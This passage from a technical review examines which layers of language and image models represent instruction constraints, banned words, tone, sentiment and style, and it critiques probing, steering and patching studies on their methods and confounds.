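A change of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 590. In Qwen, the copied vector had a large effect where the constraint applied and a small one where it didn't. The layers above must have combined it with the rest of the prompt, because otherwise it would have pushed the answer towards driving in both versions. In GPT-OSS, the patch had no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the information is present in GPT-OSS but doesn't reach the model's decision.

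This difference could not have been predicted from the probes. Both probes were accurate, and the strength of their signal correlated only weakly with each model's preference. The correlation was lower in Qwen (0.125), where the patch worked, than in GPT-OSS (0.224).

However, the null result in GPT-OSS has other possible explanations. Probe accuracy was already 87.5 per cent at layer 4 and stayed between 86 and 88 per cent in later layers, so the probe may have detected differences in wording. The choice of layer 20 was also arbitrary, because probe accuracy was the same at layer 7. More importantly, the patch replaced the entire vector from which the model computes its next token, with only four layers remaining. If that changes nothing, then either those four layers retrieve the relevant information from other positions, or stating the constraint has little effect on the model's preference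 at this token. The second explanation is quite possible, because GPT-OSS normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its answer may not be determined yet. Measuring the same preference on the unpatched prompts that state the constraint would show whether there was any effect to transfer. Li and colleagues suggest that patching several layers at once might work.

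## Where required words, forbidden words, length and format appear

Researchers can also compare constraints by building a steering vector for each and looking for the layer where it works best. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) did this for format, length and single words in four small chat models: Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. Most of the requests came from IFEval.

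Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the same requests with and without an instruction such as "answer in JSON", taken at the last token of the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues added it at one layer, at every token position. To choose the layer, they tested several on held-out requests and discarded any where steering made the text suspiciously predictable, which often means that the model is repeating itself. From the rest, they chose the layer where the model followed the instruction most often, taking the earliest if there was a tie.

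Without a written instruction, the models met the format demands about 10 per cent of the time by accident, since an answer may happen to contain no commas, for example. Steering raised this to about 30 per cent. With a written instruction, compliance was between 60 and 90 per cent before steering, and steering noticeably raised it in two of the four models. A vector built from requests to be brief made Phi-3 comply more often with limits of one to five sentences. As the vector's weight rose from 0 to 20 to 40, one film plot shrank from 324 words to 81 to 23. Vectors for single words made Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B use required words more often and forbidden words less often, with or without a written instruction.

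### Which layers worked best

For length, Stolfo and colleagues steered at layer 12 of 32 in Phi-3 and layer 16 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, both about 38 per cent of the way up. Zhang and colleagues' probes began to predict the length of an upcoming answer at a similar depth, around layer 10 of 28. Stolfo and colleagues don't publish length results for other layers, so we can't tell how much worse layer 6 or layer 24 would have been.

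For format, the best layer varied widely. The first number in each cell below is the layer they chose for prompts without a written instruction, and the second is the layer for prompts with one. A dash means that no layer helped:

| Instruction | Phi-3 (32 layers) | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Mistral 7B (32) | Gemma 2 9B (42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All lowercase | 18 / 30 | 17 / 7 | 18 / 6 | 22 / – |
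| All capitals | 28 / 22 | 11 / 11 | 28 / 30 | 28 / 8 |
| No commas | 10 / 12 | 11 / 5 | 14 / 26 | 22 / – |
| Bulleted list | 20 / 16 | 5 / – | 24 / 12 | 16 / 12 |
| JSON | – / 6 | – / 13 | 16 / – | – / 10 |

Much of this variation could be noise. Stolfo and colleagues chose each of these layers using only eight requests per instruction, so one extra success raises a layer's score by 12.5 percentage points. If the model already gets seven of the eight answers right with a written instruction, the choice of layer depends entirely on the eighth.

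The layers chosen for answering in a particular language, which the study counts as a format, were much more consistent. For prompts without a written instruction, 44 of the 46 layers lie between 47 and 74 per cent of the way up the network. This may be because a model almost never answers an English question in Finnish by accident, so a few successes are enough to identify a good layer.

For single words, Stolfo and colleagues tried only layers in the last quarter or so of each network: 24, 26 and 28 in Phi-3, and 22 and 24 in Gemma 2 2B. In Phi-3, they chose layer 24 for required words and layer 28 for forbidden words. In Gemma, the order was reversed, with layer 22 for forbidden words and layer 24 for required words. Because they didn't try earlier layers, these results don't show that a network handles words later than length.

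### A vector for avoiding a word can promote it

Stolfo and colleagues first built their vectors for forbidden words like the others, from requests with and without a ban. They then multiplied the vectors by the model's output matrix to see which tokens each one favoured. At layer 30 of Phi-3, the vector for avoiding "fish" favoured "fish", "Fish" and "marine", and the one for avoiding "books" favoured "books" and "book". Not every vector favoured the word it was meant to avoid; the one for "adult", for instance, favoured "youth" and "children". Steering with these vectors worked worse than subtracting a vector for *including* the word, which is the method they adopted.

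A likely reason is that a ban has to name the word. If the parts simply add up, then

inclusion vector = mention of the word + demand to use it

exclusion vector = mention of the word + demand to avoid it

Suppose mentioning "fish" raises the word's score by 3, asking the model to use it adds another 2, and asking the model to avoid it subtracts 1. The exclusion vector then raises the score by 2, while subtracting the inclusion vector lowers it by 5. Most of that drop comes from removing the effect of the mention, so the method can succeed without showing how the model represents a ban.

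The requests often had nothing to do with the forbidden word, so its score would have started low and could rise without getting near the top. The rise therefore doesn't mean that every ban backfires.

Subtracting the exclusion vector from the inclusion vector would cancel the mention and leave only the difference between the two demands, which is 3 in the example. Steering with that difference would better test whether the model can use the demand alone.

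Three things are easy to confuse here, and each could appear at a different depth:

- *Presence*: the network registers that a word occurs in the text.
- *Demand*: it registers whether the prompt asks for the word or forbids it.
- *Probability*: it makes the word more or less likely to come next.

Steering at layer 28 of 32 can work by changing only a word's probability, because few layers remain to use the vector in any other way. The strength that the vectors needed also suggests that a model doesn't normally rely on this signal alone. Stolfo and colleagues started with the average strength that each vector has when the model reads a real instruction. This was sometimes too weak to affect the output, particularly in Gemma 2 2B, so they tried weights up to about twice as large. They suggest that the average includes prompts where the model would have ignored the instruction. But a model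 that reads a real instruction can also attend to the required word again each time it writes a token, and a single vector can't replace that.

### What happens when a ban fails

*Semantic Gravity Wells* follows the probability of a forbidden word through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The study took 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer, such as a request to name the capital of France in one word, and then banned that answer. The model broke the ban more often when the word was more probable without it. It used the word in 5 per cent of samples when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when it was at least 0.8.

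Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stays near zero through layer 21 and rises only in layers 22 to 27, the last six. The same late rise occurs without a ban, so it doesn't show that bans in particular take effect late. With a ban, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model complies, but keeps rising when it doesn't.

For prompts where the word started with a probability of at least 0.8, the averages were as follows:

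| | Ban obeyed | Ban broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the word's first token, no ban | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Probability of the word's first token, with ban | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Fall in the whole word's probability | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| MLP block's effect on the word's score, layer 27 | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention's effect on the word's score, layer 27 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The 0.22 figure makes successful bans look weaker than they are because it covers only the first token, which other words can share. The whole word's average probability fell by 0.90, so it was at most 0.10 afterwards.

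The last two rows show that attention pushes against the forbidden word while the MLP block pushes towards it, and that both contributions differ between the two outcomes. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical. The study concludes that the MLP difference is larger. However, these figures cover only the forbidden word's score, and the output depends on its lead over the alternatives. If the MLP block had raised every candidate's score by the same extra 2.7, the probabilities wouldn't have changed. The effect on the margin over the runner-up would be more informative.

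The study then copied the stream at the last prompt token from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time, using 250 of the prompts. This is how the word's probability changed:

| Patch after layer | 0–17 | 18–19 | 20–23 | 24–25 | 26–27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban obeyed | less than 0.01 | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Ban broken | less than 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.14 to −0.05 | −0.15 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.11 |

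The early layers may still process the ban even though there is no effect before layer 18, because later layers can attend to the tokens that state it and apply it again.

The first row shows that layers 26 and 27 can reapply most of the suppression by themselves. A patch after layer 27, which no later layer can undo, restores 0.38 of the word's probability, while a patch after layer 25 restores at most 0.07. The two layers may do less of the suppression in a normal run, where earlier layers have already contributed.

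The negative numbers in the second row are largely due to which prompts the study patched, so they don't show that a broken ban generally makes the word more likely. The study drew equally from five ranges of starting probability, so only a fifth of the broken bans it patched come from the highest range. In the full set, 438 of the 624 broken bans come from that range, and the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.19.

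When the model broke a ban in the lowest range, the banned word's probability rose by 0.41 on average. The study treats this as a sign that naming a word can prime the model to say it. But a large rise is almost inevitable in these cases, because the study counts a ban as broken only if the word becomes the model's top choice, and the top choice rarely has a probability below 0.2. The model broke the ban on 62 of the 1,004 prompts in that range, which is more informative and suggests that priming is real but uncommon.

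### Do earlier layers matter too?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, seem to contradict this account. They disabled more than 1,000 attention heads in the 32-layer model Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and measured how this changed the probability of a forbidden word. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the word. Layers 8 to 16 contained both strong suppressors and strong amplifiers, and effects were generally smaller from layer 20 onwards. Typically, 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80 per cent of the amplification.

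Both results could be right. A network might interpret the ban early, at the tokens that state it, and apply it late, at the token where the answer begins. Disabling a head normally affects every position, so it can disrupt the interpretation, whereas the patches in *Semantic Gravity Wells* changed activations only at the last prompt token. The prompts also differ, because Mann and colleagues placed up to 1,024 tokens of other text between the ban and the point where they measured the word's probability.

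Their figures are hard to interpret without a control. In one of their prompts, the model has to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep. A head that makes "sheep" more likely in any text about farms would count as an amplifier, even if it had nothing to do with the ban. Disabling the same heads on prompts without a ban would show which of them respond to the ban itself.

### Reading which words are in a text

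Presence is the easiest of the three to measure. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained probes to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, and others to judge how long it was. They used BERT's vector for a special token at the start of the sentence. These are the probes' accuracies, in per cent:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
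| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which word | 24.9 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 43.4 | 49.1 |
| Sentence length | 93.9 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 77.0 | 69.5 |

The rise at layer 2 probably has more to do with the special token's position than with the word. The special token isn't part of the sentence, so attention first has to bring the information there. At the word's own position, the embedding already identifies it.

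Training causes part of the later decline. When BERT's weights were random, sentence length could still be predicted from its last layer with 91 per cent accuracy, about 21 points higher than after training. But accuracy at finding the word was barely above chance at every layer of the untrained network.

More recent models show a similar decline. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used linear probes for the same kinds of task on the last token in six OPT and Pythia models. Word presence and sentence length became harder to read with depth, while more abstract properties, such as whether someone had swapped two clauses, were easiest to read around the middle. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. In five models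 with about 7 billion parameters, texts whose last-token vectors were close together in the middle layers often had vectors that were far apart in the first layer. The researchers infer that the middle layers organise texts by more abstract features than the ones the network starts with.

Some surface properties remain readable for longer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed Qwen2.5-3B for how often a given letter occurs in a word. For most letters, the count was readable by the middle layers and remained so at the word's final token.

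A word that fades at one position may also remain perfectly clear at another. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, showed this for banned concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to tell prompts that evoke a concept from similar prompts that don't. They then applied the probes to prompts that banned the concept, leaving out any answers that broke the ban. The probes' output runs from 0 to 1, and this is how much higher it was with a ban than when the prompt never raised the concept:

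| Where they probed | Largest difference | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | 0.28 | 3 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.63 | 1 |
| Tokens that name the concept | 0.81 | 4 |

At the last token, the difference shrank in deeper layers. In the average over all tokens, it stayed high through nearly the whole network.

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a model keeps representing a concept even while it successfully avoids it. This is true, but a probe would be expected to find the concept because the average includes the tokens that name it. They also tested bans that described the concept without naming it, and the difference remained. The probe therefore isn't only recognising the word, though a description also brings the concept into the prompt. These results are evidence that the concept is present, and they would look much the same if the prompt had asked the model to use the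 word.

### Isolating the demand

To distinguish a constraint from the mere mention of a concept, a researcher has to keep the mention constant and change only the instruction. Some of Ramnauth and Scassellati's comparisons nearly do this. At the last token, a banned concept fades after the first few layers, while a concept that is mentioned but not banned stays readable through the middle and later layers. But a model is also more likely to be about to discuss a concept if it is allowed to, so the probe could be detecting the upcoming text.

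They also compared where attention goes. On average, the model attended slightly less to the tokens naming a concept when the prompt banned it than when the prompt only mentioned it. Some heads attended more, most clearly one in layer 14 of 32, whose attention to those tokens was 0.068 higher under a ban (each head's attention adds up to 1). That head responds to the difference between a ban and a mention, but it may not help the model comply. *Semantic Gravity Wells* found that attention did not separate bans that worked from bans that failed. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes.

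A more direct test would use pairs of prompts such as "include the word fish" and "leave out the word fish". A probe trained on some words and phrasings, and tested on others, could succeed only by detecting whether the word is required or forbidden. The answers to both prompts should be ones that couldn't start with "fish", because otherwise the probe might detect the word's probability instead. The first layer where the probe works would be a reasonable estimate of where the requirement or ban appears at the last token. Swapping the two prompts' activations at that layer would then show whether the model uses this information.

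A network can also avoid words without being told to in the prompt. In Agarwal's recipe experiment, the prompts never mentioned the five banned ingredients, so the avoidance came entirely from fine-tuning. The model avoided the ingredients about equally well whether it was trained to imitate recipes without them or rewarded for leaving them out.

The fine-tuned models seem to have learned to make certain words less likely, rather than to follow a rule about their own recipes. Agarwal asked the models what a professional chef would use in the traditional version of each dish. The original model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93 per cent of dishes. This fell to 36 per cent after imitation training and 14 per cent after reward training. The models also became worse at listing the ingredients they avoid. When Agarwal rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients in its own recipes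 but naming them in a chef's, it named them almost everywhere.

This may help explain why the best probe in that experiment, at layer 24, beat the baseline by only 6.4 points. If training mainly lowered the probability of five words, the last prompt token might hold little information about the ban, because the effect could arise only when the model is about to write "butter". The model's own answer when asked which ingredients it would use was a better predictor, at 87.8 per cent against the probe's 83.8.

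Some dishes never needed the banned ingredient. To separate the ban from this confound, Agarwal suggests repeating the experiment with a ban on an outdated function in a programming library, because the task then determines whether the ban applies.

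## Where tone and style appear, in text and in images

Researchers study a tone by comparing texts that have it with texts that don't, but the two groups usually contain different words. A probe that only detects words like "hey" and "gonna" will therefore seem to detect informality, even in the earliest layers.

### When the words give the tone away

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied a difference in tone that is also a difference in vocabulary. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version of each request used phrasing that sociolinguists associate more with women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" and "our", and expressive adjectives. The other used the direct phrasing they associate more with men. The phrasing affected the answers; for example, GPT-4 wrote less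 formal emails and job applications when the request was hedged.

They probed the 28-layer model Llama 3.2 3B to find where a network represents the difference, using activations averaged over all tokens. The probe was right about 50 per cent of the time on the embeddings and 96.2 per cent after the first layer. Its accuracy peaked at 98.8 per cent at layer 5 and stayed above 96 per cent through the last layer.

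The chance-level result for the embeddings is hard to believe. An average of embeddings works much like a word count, and the email requests averaged 9.0 hedges in one version and 3.3 in the other, so a linear probe should easily beat chance. A mistake in extracting these vectors seems more likely than a tone that a probe can't detect in the embeddings but can detect almost perfectly one layer later. The jump at layer 1 is therefore poor evidence that layer 1 computes the tone.

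Van Koevering and Field also copied activations from the direct version of each request into the hedged version, one layer at a time. They measured how far this moved the model's distribution over the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

| Layer patched | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average divergence | 6.57 | 6.55 | 6.52 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 5.89 | 5.44 |

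Patching had the most effect at layer 0 and the probe did best at layer 5, but neither method picks out one layer, because both curves are nearly flat in this part of the network. The average patching effects at layers 0 and 7 differ by 0.18, while the effects on individual requests have a standard deviation of about 3.5. The two peaks are also probably four layers apart instead of five. The probes count the embeddings as layer 0, while the patches cover only the 28 transformer layers, so layer 4 in the table is probably the probes' layer 5.

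An early peak would mean little in any case, because patching near the bottom of the network is almost the same as giving the model the other request's words. The divergence also counts any change in the next-token prediction, including changes that occur because the patch disrupts the model's processing. The two versions usually differ in length, so their tokens don't line up and a copied vector can end up in the middle of the wrong phrase. Copying activations from an unrelated request of similar length would show how much of the effect comes from this disruption.

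Moderate steering towards hedged phrasing at layer 5 made the model write things like "I'm not sure", but equally strong steering in the opposite direction broke the formatting instead of making the text more direct.

### One word, two registers

A better comparison uses the same word in different registers, so that a probe can't separate the examples by detecting the word alone. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, collected 8,621 examples in English, Hebrew and Russian of words with both a literal and a slang sense. For example, "fire" is literal in a sentence about the fire of London and slang in "That movie was straight fire".

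They looked for the difference in Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with 42 layers, using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …

Each d(i) is a direction in the dictionary, b is a constant vector, and f(i) is the strength of direction i, which is never negative. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding h accurately with few active directions, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any token. Researchers call these directions *features*. If the stream stores properties in superposition, an autoencoder may be able to separate them. The dictionaries in this study have 131,072 features per layer.

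For every feature, Kialy and colleagues calculated

Δ = share of slang uses where it is active − share of literal uses where it is active

At layer 20, for instance, one feature was active on 59.9 per cent of the English slang tokens and 7.8 per cent of the literal ones, a difference (Δ) of 52.1 points. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix shows that it raises the model's output scores for words like "dudes" and "funky".

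They then listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7. The model therefore seems to use some of the same features for slang in all three languages, but these are a small part of the total, since more than 200 features at each layer were on only one list.

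No single feature reliably separated slang from literal uses. When one feature at layer 20 was active, the token was slang 96.6 per cent of the time, but the feature missed 76 per cent of the slang. Others caught more than 85 per cent of the slang but also responded to many literal uses. Informality is therefore spread across features within a layer, though not necessarily across layers.

To test whether the shared features belong together, the researchers compared their directions:

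coherence = average cosine similarity within the shared set / average size of the cosine similarity to random features

| | Within the set | To random features | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 9 | 0.065 | 0.0150 | 4.3 |
| Layer 20 | 0.152 | 0.0195 | 7.8 |

The ratios overstate how similar the features in each set are. At layer 20, an average similarity of 0.152 among ten directions means that each has a similarity of about 0.49 to the average of all ten. Ten unrelated directions would have 0.32, because each is part of the average. At layer 9, the figures are 0.41 for the shared features and 0.33 for unrelated ones. The features at layer 20 have more in common, but they still point mostly in different directions.

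### What a controlled pair has to control

Using each word in both senses doesn't remove vocabulary completely, because Kialy and colleagues pooled all the words before calculating Δ. Suppose the data contained only two words, in these numbers:

| | Slang uses | Literal uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "fire" | 90 | 10 |
| "check" | 10 | 90 |

A feature that responds to the word "fire" in any sense would be active in 90 per cent of the slang uses and 10 per cent of the literal ones. Its Δ would be 80 points, higher than that of any real feature in the study, although it would not detect register. It could also be one of the shared features, because words for "fire" are among the targets in all three languages. In Hebrew, five words account for 78.5 per cent of the slang examples, so an imbalance in one or two of them could have a large effect.

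The shuffling test doesn't rule this out, because it mixes the labels across all the words of a language, which removes any imbalance between words along with the difference between senses. Calculating Δ for each word separately and then averaging would solve the problem. The matching test would shuffle labels only among uses of the same word.

The neighbouring words differ too. For example, "straight" is unlikely to describe a fire in London. Slang is also often praise, and one of the strongest shared features at layer 20 favours "awesome" and "coolest" as well as "swag", so it may partly represent enthusiasm. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two senses can differ in topic and emotion, and they don't claim that the features represent register alone. Examples with equal amounts of slang for good and bad things would help to separate register from enthusiasm.

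A constraint such as "be formal" often has no single word to hold constant. One could instead train a probe on texts that differ in some signs of formality, such as greetings and contractions, and test it on texts that differ only in other signs, such as sentence structure. A probe that had learned only particular words would fail on the second set. One could also use conditional probing with the embeddings as a baseline, which measures only the information a layer adds beyond the words themselves.

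### Steering register at two layers

Steering separately tests whether the features relate to register in general. Kialy and colleagues used the average direction of the shared features as a steering vector and had GPT-4o-mini rate the formality of each completion. Its ratings agreed moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.62). Steering towards slang lowered formality in all three languages, and also in six others not used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic. Random features had almost no effect in the two languages where the researchers tried them. A feature for "fire" alone would be unlikely to have this effect, so the set very likely contains something about informality.

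They also tried features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two languages but not for the one they were steering. The table gives the correlation between the strength of the push and formality, so a number closer to −1 means better control:

| Features | English | Hebrew | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by all three languages, layer 9 | −0.623 | −0.637 | −0.631 |
| Shared by all three languages, layer 20 | −0.506 | −0.398 | −0.505 |
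| Shared by the other two only, layer 9 | −0.701 | −0.675 | −0.628 |
| Shared by the other two only, layer 20 | −0.724 | −0.768 | −0.770 |

Steering with the features that all three languages share worked better at layer 9 than at layer 20, even though the set at layer 20 is more coherent. Steering with the other features worked better at layer 20. So the study doesn't show that either layer is consistently better for controlling register.

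The correlations also depend on the strengths tested. For English at layer 20, the correlation for the shared features was −0.506 over six strengths between −150 and 100, but −0.791 with only −150, 0 and 150. The residual stream vector usually grows longer with depth, so a push of the same size is relatively weaker at layer 20 than at earlier layers. Scaling each push to the vector's length would make the layers easier to compare.

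The more basic limitation is that the study examined only two layers in detail, layers 9 and 20. These are 21 and 48 per cent of the way up the network, so even the one the study treats as deep is in the lower half. The researchers also looked at layer 31, but dropped it because hardly any features there were active often enough at the target words. Two layers are too few to show how gradually register develops. It might build up steadily from layer 9 to layer 20, or it might be complete by layer 5 and only change its form afterwards.

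The apparent change of form is uncertain. At layer 9, 892 features were active on at least 5 per cent of the slang tokens and met a minimum for overall activity, compared with 169 at layer 20. The model may represent slang more compactly at layer 20, but each layer has its own autoencoder, and the number would also drop if layer 20's autoencoder used fewer features for all text. Slang activated more features than literal language at layer 9 and fewer at layer 20, which is better evidence of a change.

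### Sentiment moves from words to phrases

Sentiment is easier to follow across layers, because context can reverse the tone of a word. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. They used short, artificial film reviews and compared five ways of finding the direction, including the difference in means and a linear probe. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

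They then followed individual words through the network. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" are negative but the message is encouraging. At layer 1 of 12, both words were on the negative side of the direction, and within a few layers they had moved to the positive side. Across 27 such examples, between 78 and 100 per cent of the negated words had changed sides by layer 10, depending on how the researchers had found the direction. A researcher could therefore find sentiment at layer 1 or several layers later, depending on whether the texts contain negation. Without negation, the words and the message have the same tone, so researchers can't tell which of the two a probe has detected.

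To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues patched only the part of the stream that lies along it:

h′ = h + (h(source) · v − h · v)v

v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h(source) comes from a review with the opposite sentiment. In Pythia 1.4B, the best such patch reversed the model's judgement of 53.5 per cent of phrases from real film reviews, against 0.6 per cent for a random direction. That result needed a direction trained specifically to change the output. The plain difference in means reversed 17.4 per cent. Patches based on the artificial reviews tended to carry over best to real ones near the middle of the network, which suggests that sentiment is at its most general there.

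Much of the sentiment was stored at punctuation marks. In one task, a story says that John hates parties and that someone else loves them, and Pythia 2.8B has to predict how John feels about an invitation. The researchers reversed the sentiment at different tokens while keeping every head's attention pattern fixed. Reversing it throughout the phrases about parties, including the commas, cut the model's preference for the right answer by 75 per cent. Reversing it only at the words cut that preference by 38 per cent, and only at the commas by 37 per cent. In a version with full stops, the punctuation had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when the rest of the story followed immediately, and 1.15 times their effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text came in between.

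The same thing happened with real reviews. The researchers kept only reviews that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing it only from the commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent. Replacing the commas' entire vectors with an average vector lowered it to 81 per cent, so almost all the useful information at the commas lay along the sentiment direction.

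A gradual rise in sentiment at the last token could therefore come from attention copying sentiment information from earlier commas. The ablations covered every layer at once, so we can't tell from them at which depth this copying happens.

### Separating content from style in a picture

Researchers have been separating content from style for longer in images than in text. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015), a photograph of a riverfront takes on the look of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The method uses a network with 16 convolutional layers, trained to recognise objects. Each layer applies a set of filters at every position in the image, and F(i, k) is the response of filter i at position k.

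Content is simply these responses at the tenth layer. Reconstructing an image from them preserves the objects and their arrangement but loses the exact pixels. Style is the *Gram matrix*, which records how strongly each pair of filters responds in the same places:

G(i, j) = sum over positions k of F(i, k) × F(j, k)

Suppose one filter responds to blue and another to swirls, and the image has four positions:

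| | Blue | Swirl | G(blue, swirl) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue swirls on the left | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Blue swirls on the right | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Plain blue, then swirls in other colours | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The Gram matrix ignores where the blue swirls are but registers that the blue and the swirls go together. To combine two pictures, the algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to minimise

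α × (difference in content from the photograph) + β × (difference in Gram matrices from the painting)

The Gram matrices come from layers 1, 3, 5, 9 and 13, so the layers used for style lie both below and above the one used for content. Matching only the lowest layer reproduces colours and small textures, and adding higher layers brings in larger structures such as long brushstrokes. In this sense, style is present throughout the network, at a different scale in each layer.

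Gatys and colleagues separate style from content mainly by the calculation they apply to the layers, not by the layers' depth. The lowest layers allow an almost perfect reconstruction of the photograph, so they contain its content too. The work therefore doesn't show that a network keeps content in deep layers and style in shallow ones, although people sometimes summarise it that way. Gatys and colleagues also note that the separation is incomplete, because usually no image matches both the content and the style perfectly.

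In the example, blue and swirls have the same average response in all three pictures, so a linear probe on averaged activations couldn't distinguish the third from the others. Likewise, if part of a writer's style lies in which features occur together, a probe that averages over tokens, like Van Koevering and Field's, could miss it at every layer.

### Where an image generator uses the word "Van Gogh"

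Text-to-image models have to produce a requested style, which makes them closer to a language model under a constraint. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, has two main parts. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors, and a network called the U-Net starts from noise and removes a little at each of many steps until an image appears. Some of the U-Net's layers, called *cross-attention* layers, take the caption's vectors as input.

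Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing to this design. They added noise to "Van Gogh" in the caption, restored a single layer, and measured how well the image matched the caption again. In the U-Net, many layers could restore an attribute, and which layers could do so differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer, for instance, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, the first self-attention layer alone, at the last token of the subject, could restore any of the attributes.

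Tracing predicted where editing works here, unlike in the language models that Hase and colleagues studied. Changing the text encoder's first self-attention layer removed an artist's style, but the same kind of change to any of the other eleven layers did not. This result depends on the encoder. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no such layer in SD-XL and DeepFloyd, two newer models with different text encoders.

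The 2024 study therefore tried another test. Most cross-attention layers received the original caption, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few neighbouring ones received a caption without the artist. If the style disappeared, those few layers controlled it. Groups of two to five layers were enough, and these are the layers where the groups began:

| Model | Objects | Style | Facts |
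| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 15 | 45 | 45 |

SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so the layers for objects and style are far apart. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, both start at the same layer. In DeepFloyd, the location depends on the caption. The group of layers for the British monarch begins at layer 6, and the group for the US president begins at layer 12.

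Style is spread over the U-Net in the first study and confined to a few layers in the second. Both findings can be true because the tests measure different things. Restoring activations shows which layers carry enough of the result to bring the style back, while changing the caption for a few layers shows where the request for a style enters the network. A request can enter at three layers and then affect what dozens of layers compute. The search also considered only groups of neighbouring layers, so it couldn't have found a style that two distant layers control together.

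Both studies intervened at every denoising step, so they don't show when in the process the style takes shape. All of these models also use a U-Net, while many newer image generators use a transformer to remove the noise. A plain stack of transformer layers has no counterpart to the U-Net's shrinking and expanding halves, so the layer numbers above can't be carried over directly to such models.

### Naming a style

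*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read images and answer in text. It built steering vectors from pairs of images with and without a concept, such as an ordinary picture and its cartoon version, then added each vector at one layer after another and recorded where it worked best. In two sizes of Gemma 3, the best layers for visual style were scattered across the whole network, while those for emotion clustered in the middle.

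The study also has an index of how evenly steering success is divided among the layers. It is 1 if all layers work equally well and close to 0 if only one works:

| Model | Style: best success rate | Style: evenness | Emotion: best success rate | Emotion: evenness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.215 | 0.253 | 0.790 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.291 | 0.164 | 0.556 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.562 | 0.157 | 0.673 | 0.272 |
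| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 0.118 | 0.488 | 0.730 | 0.394 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.154 | 0.523 | 0.900 | 0.306 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.200 | 0.443 | 0.873 | 0.314 |
| Average | 0.257 | 0.338 | 0.754 | 0.341 |

On average, style and emotion are equally spread out by this index. This is compatible with their different patterns in Gemma, because the index ignores layer order. In a ten-layer network, a concept that works only at layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 would score 0.4, and so would one that works only at layers 4 to 7.

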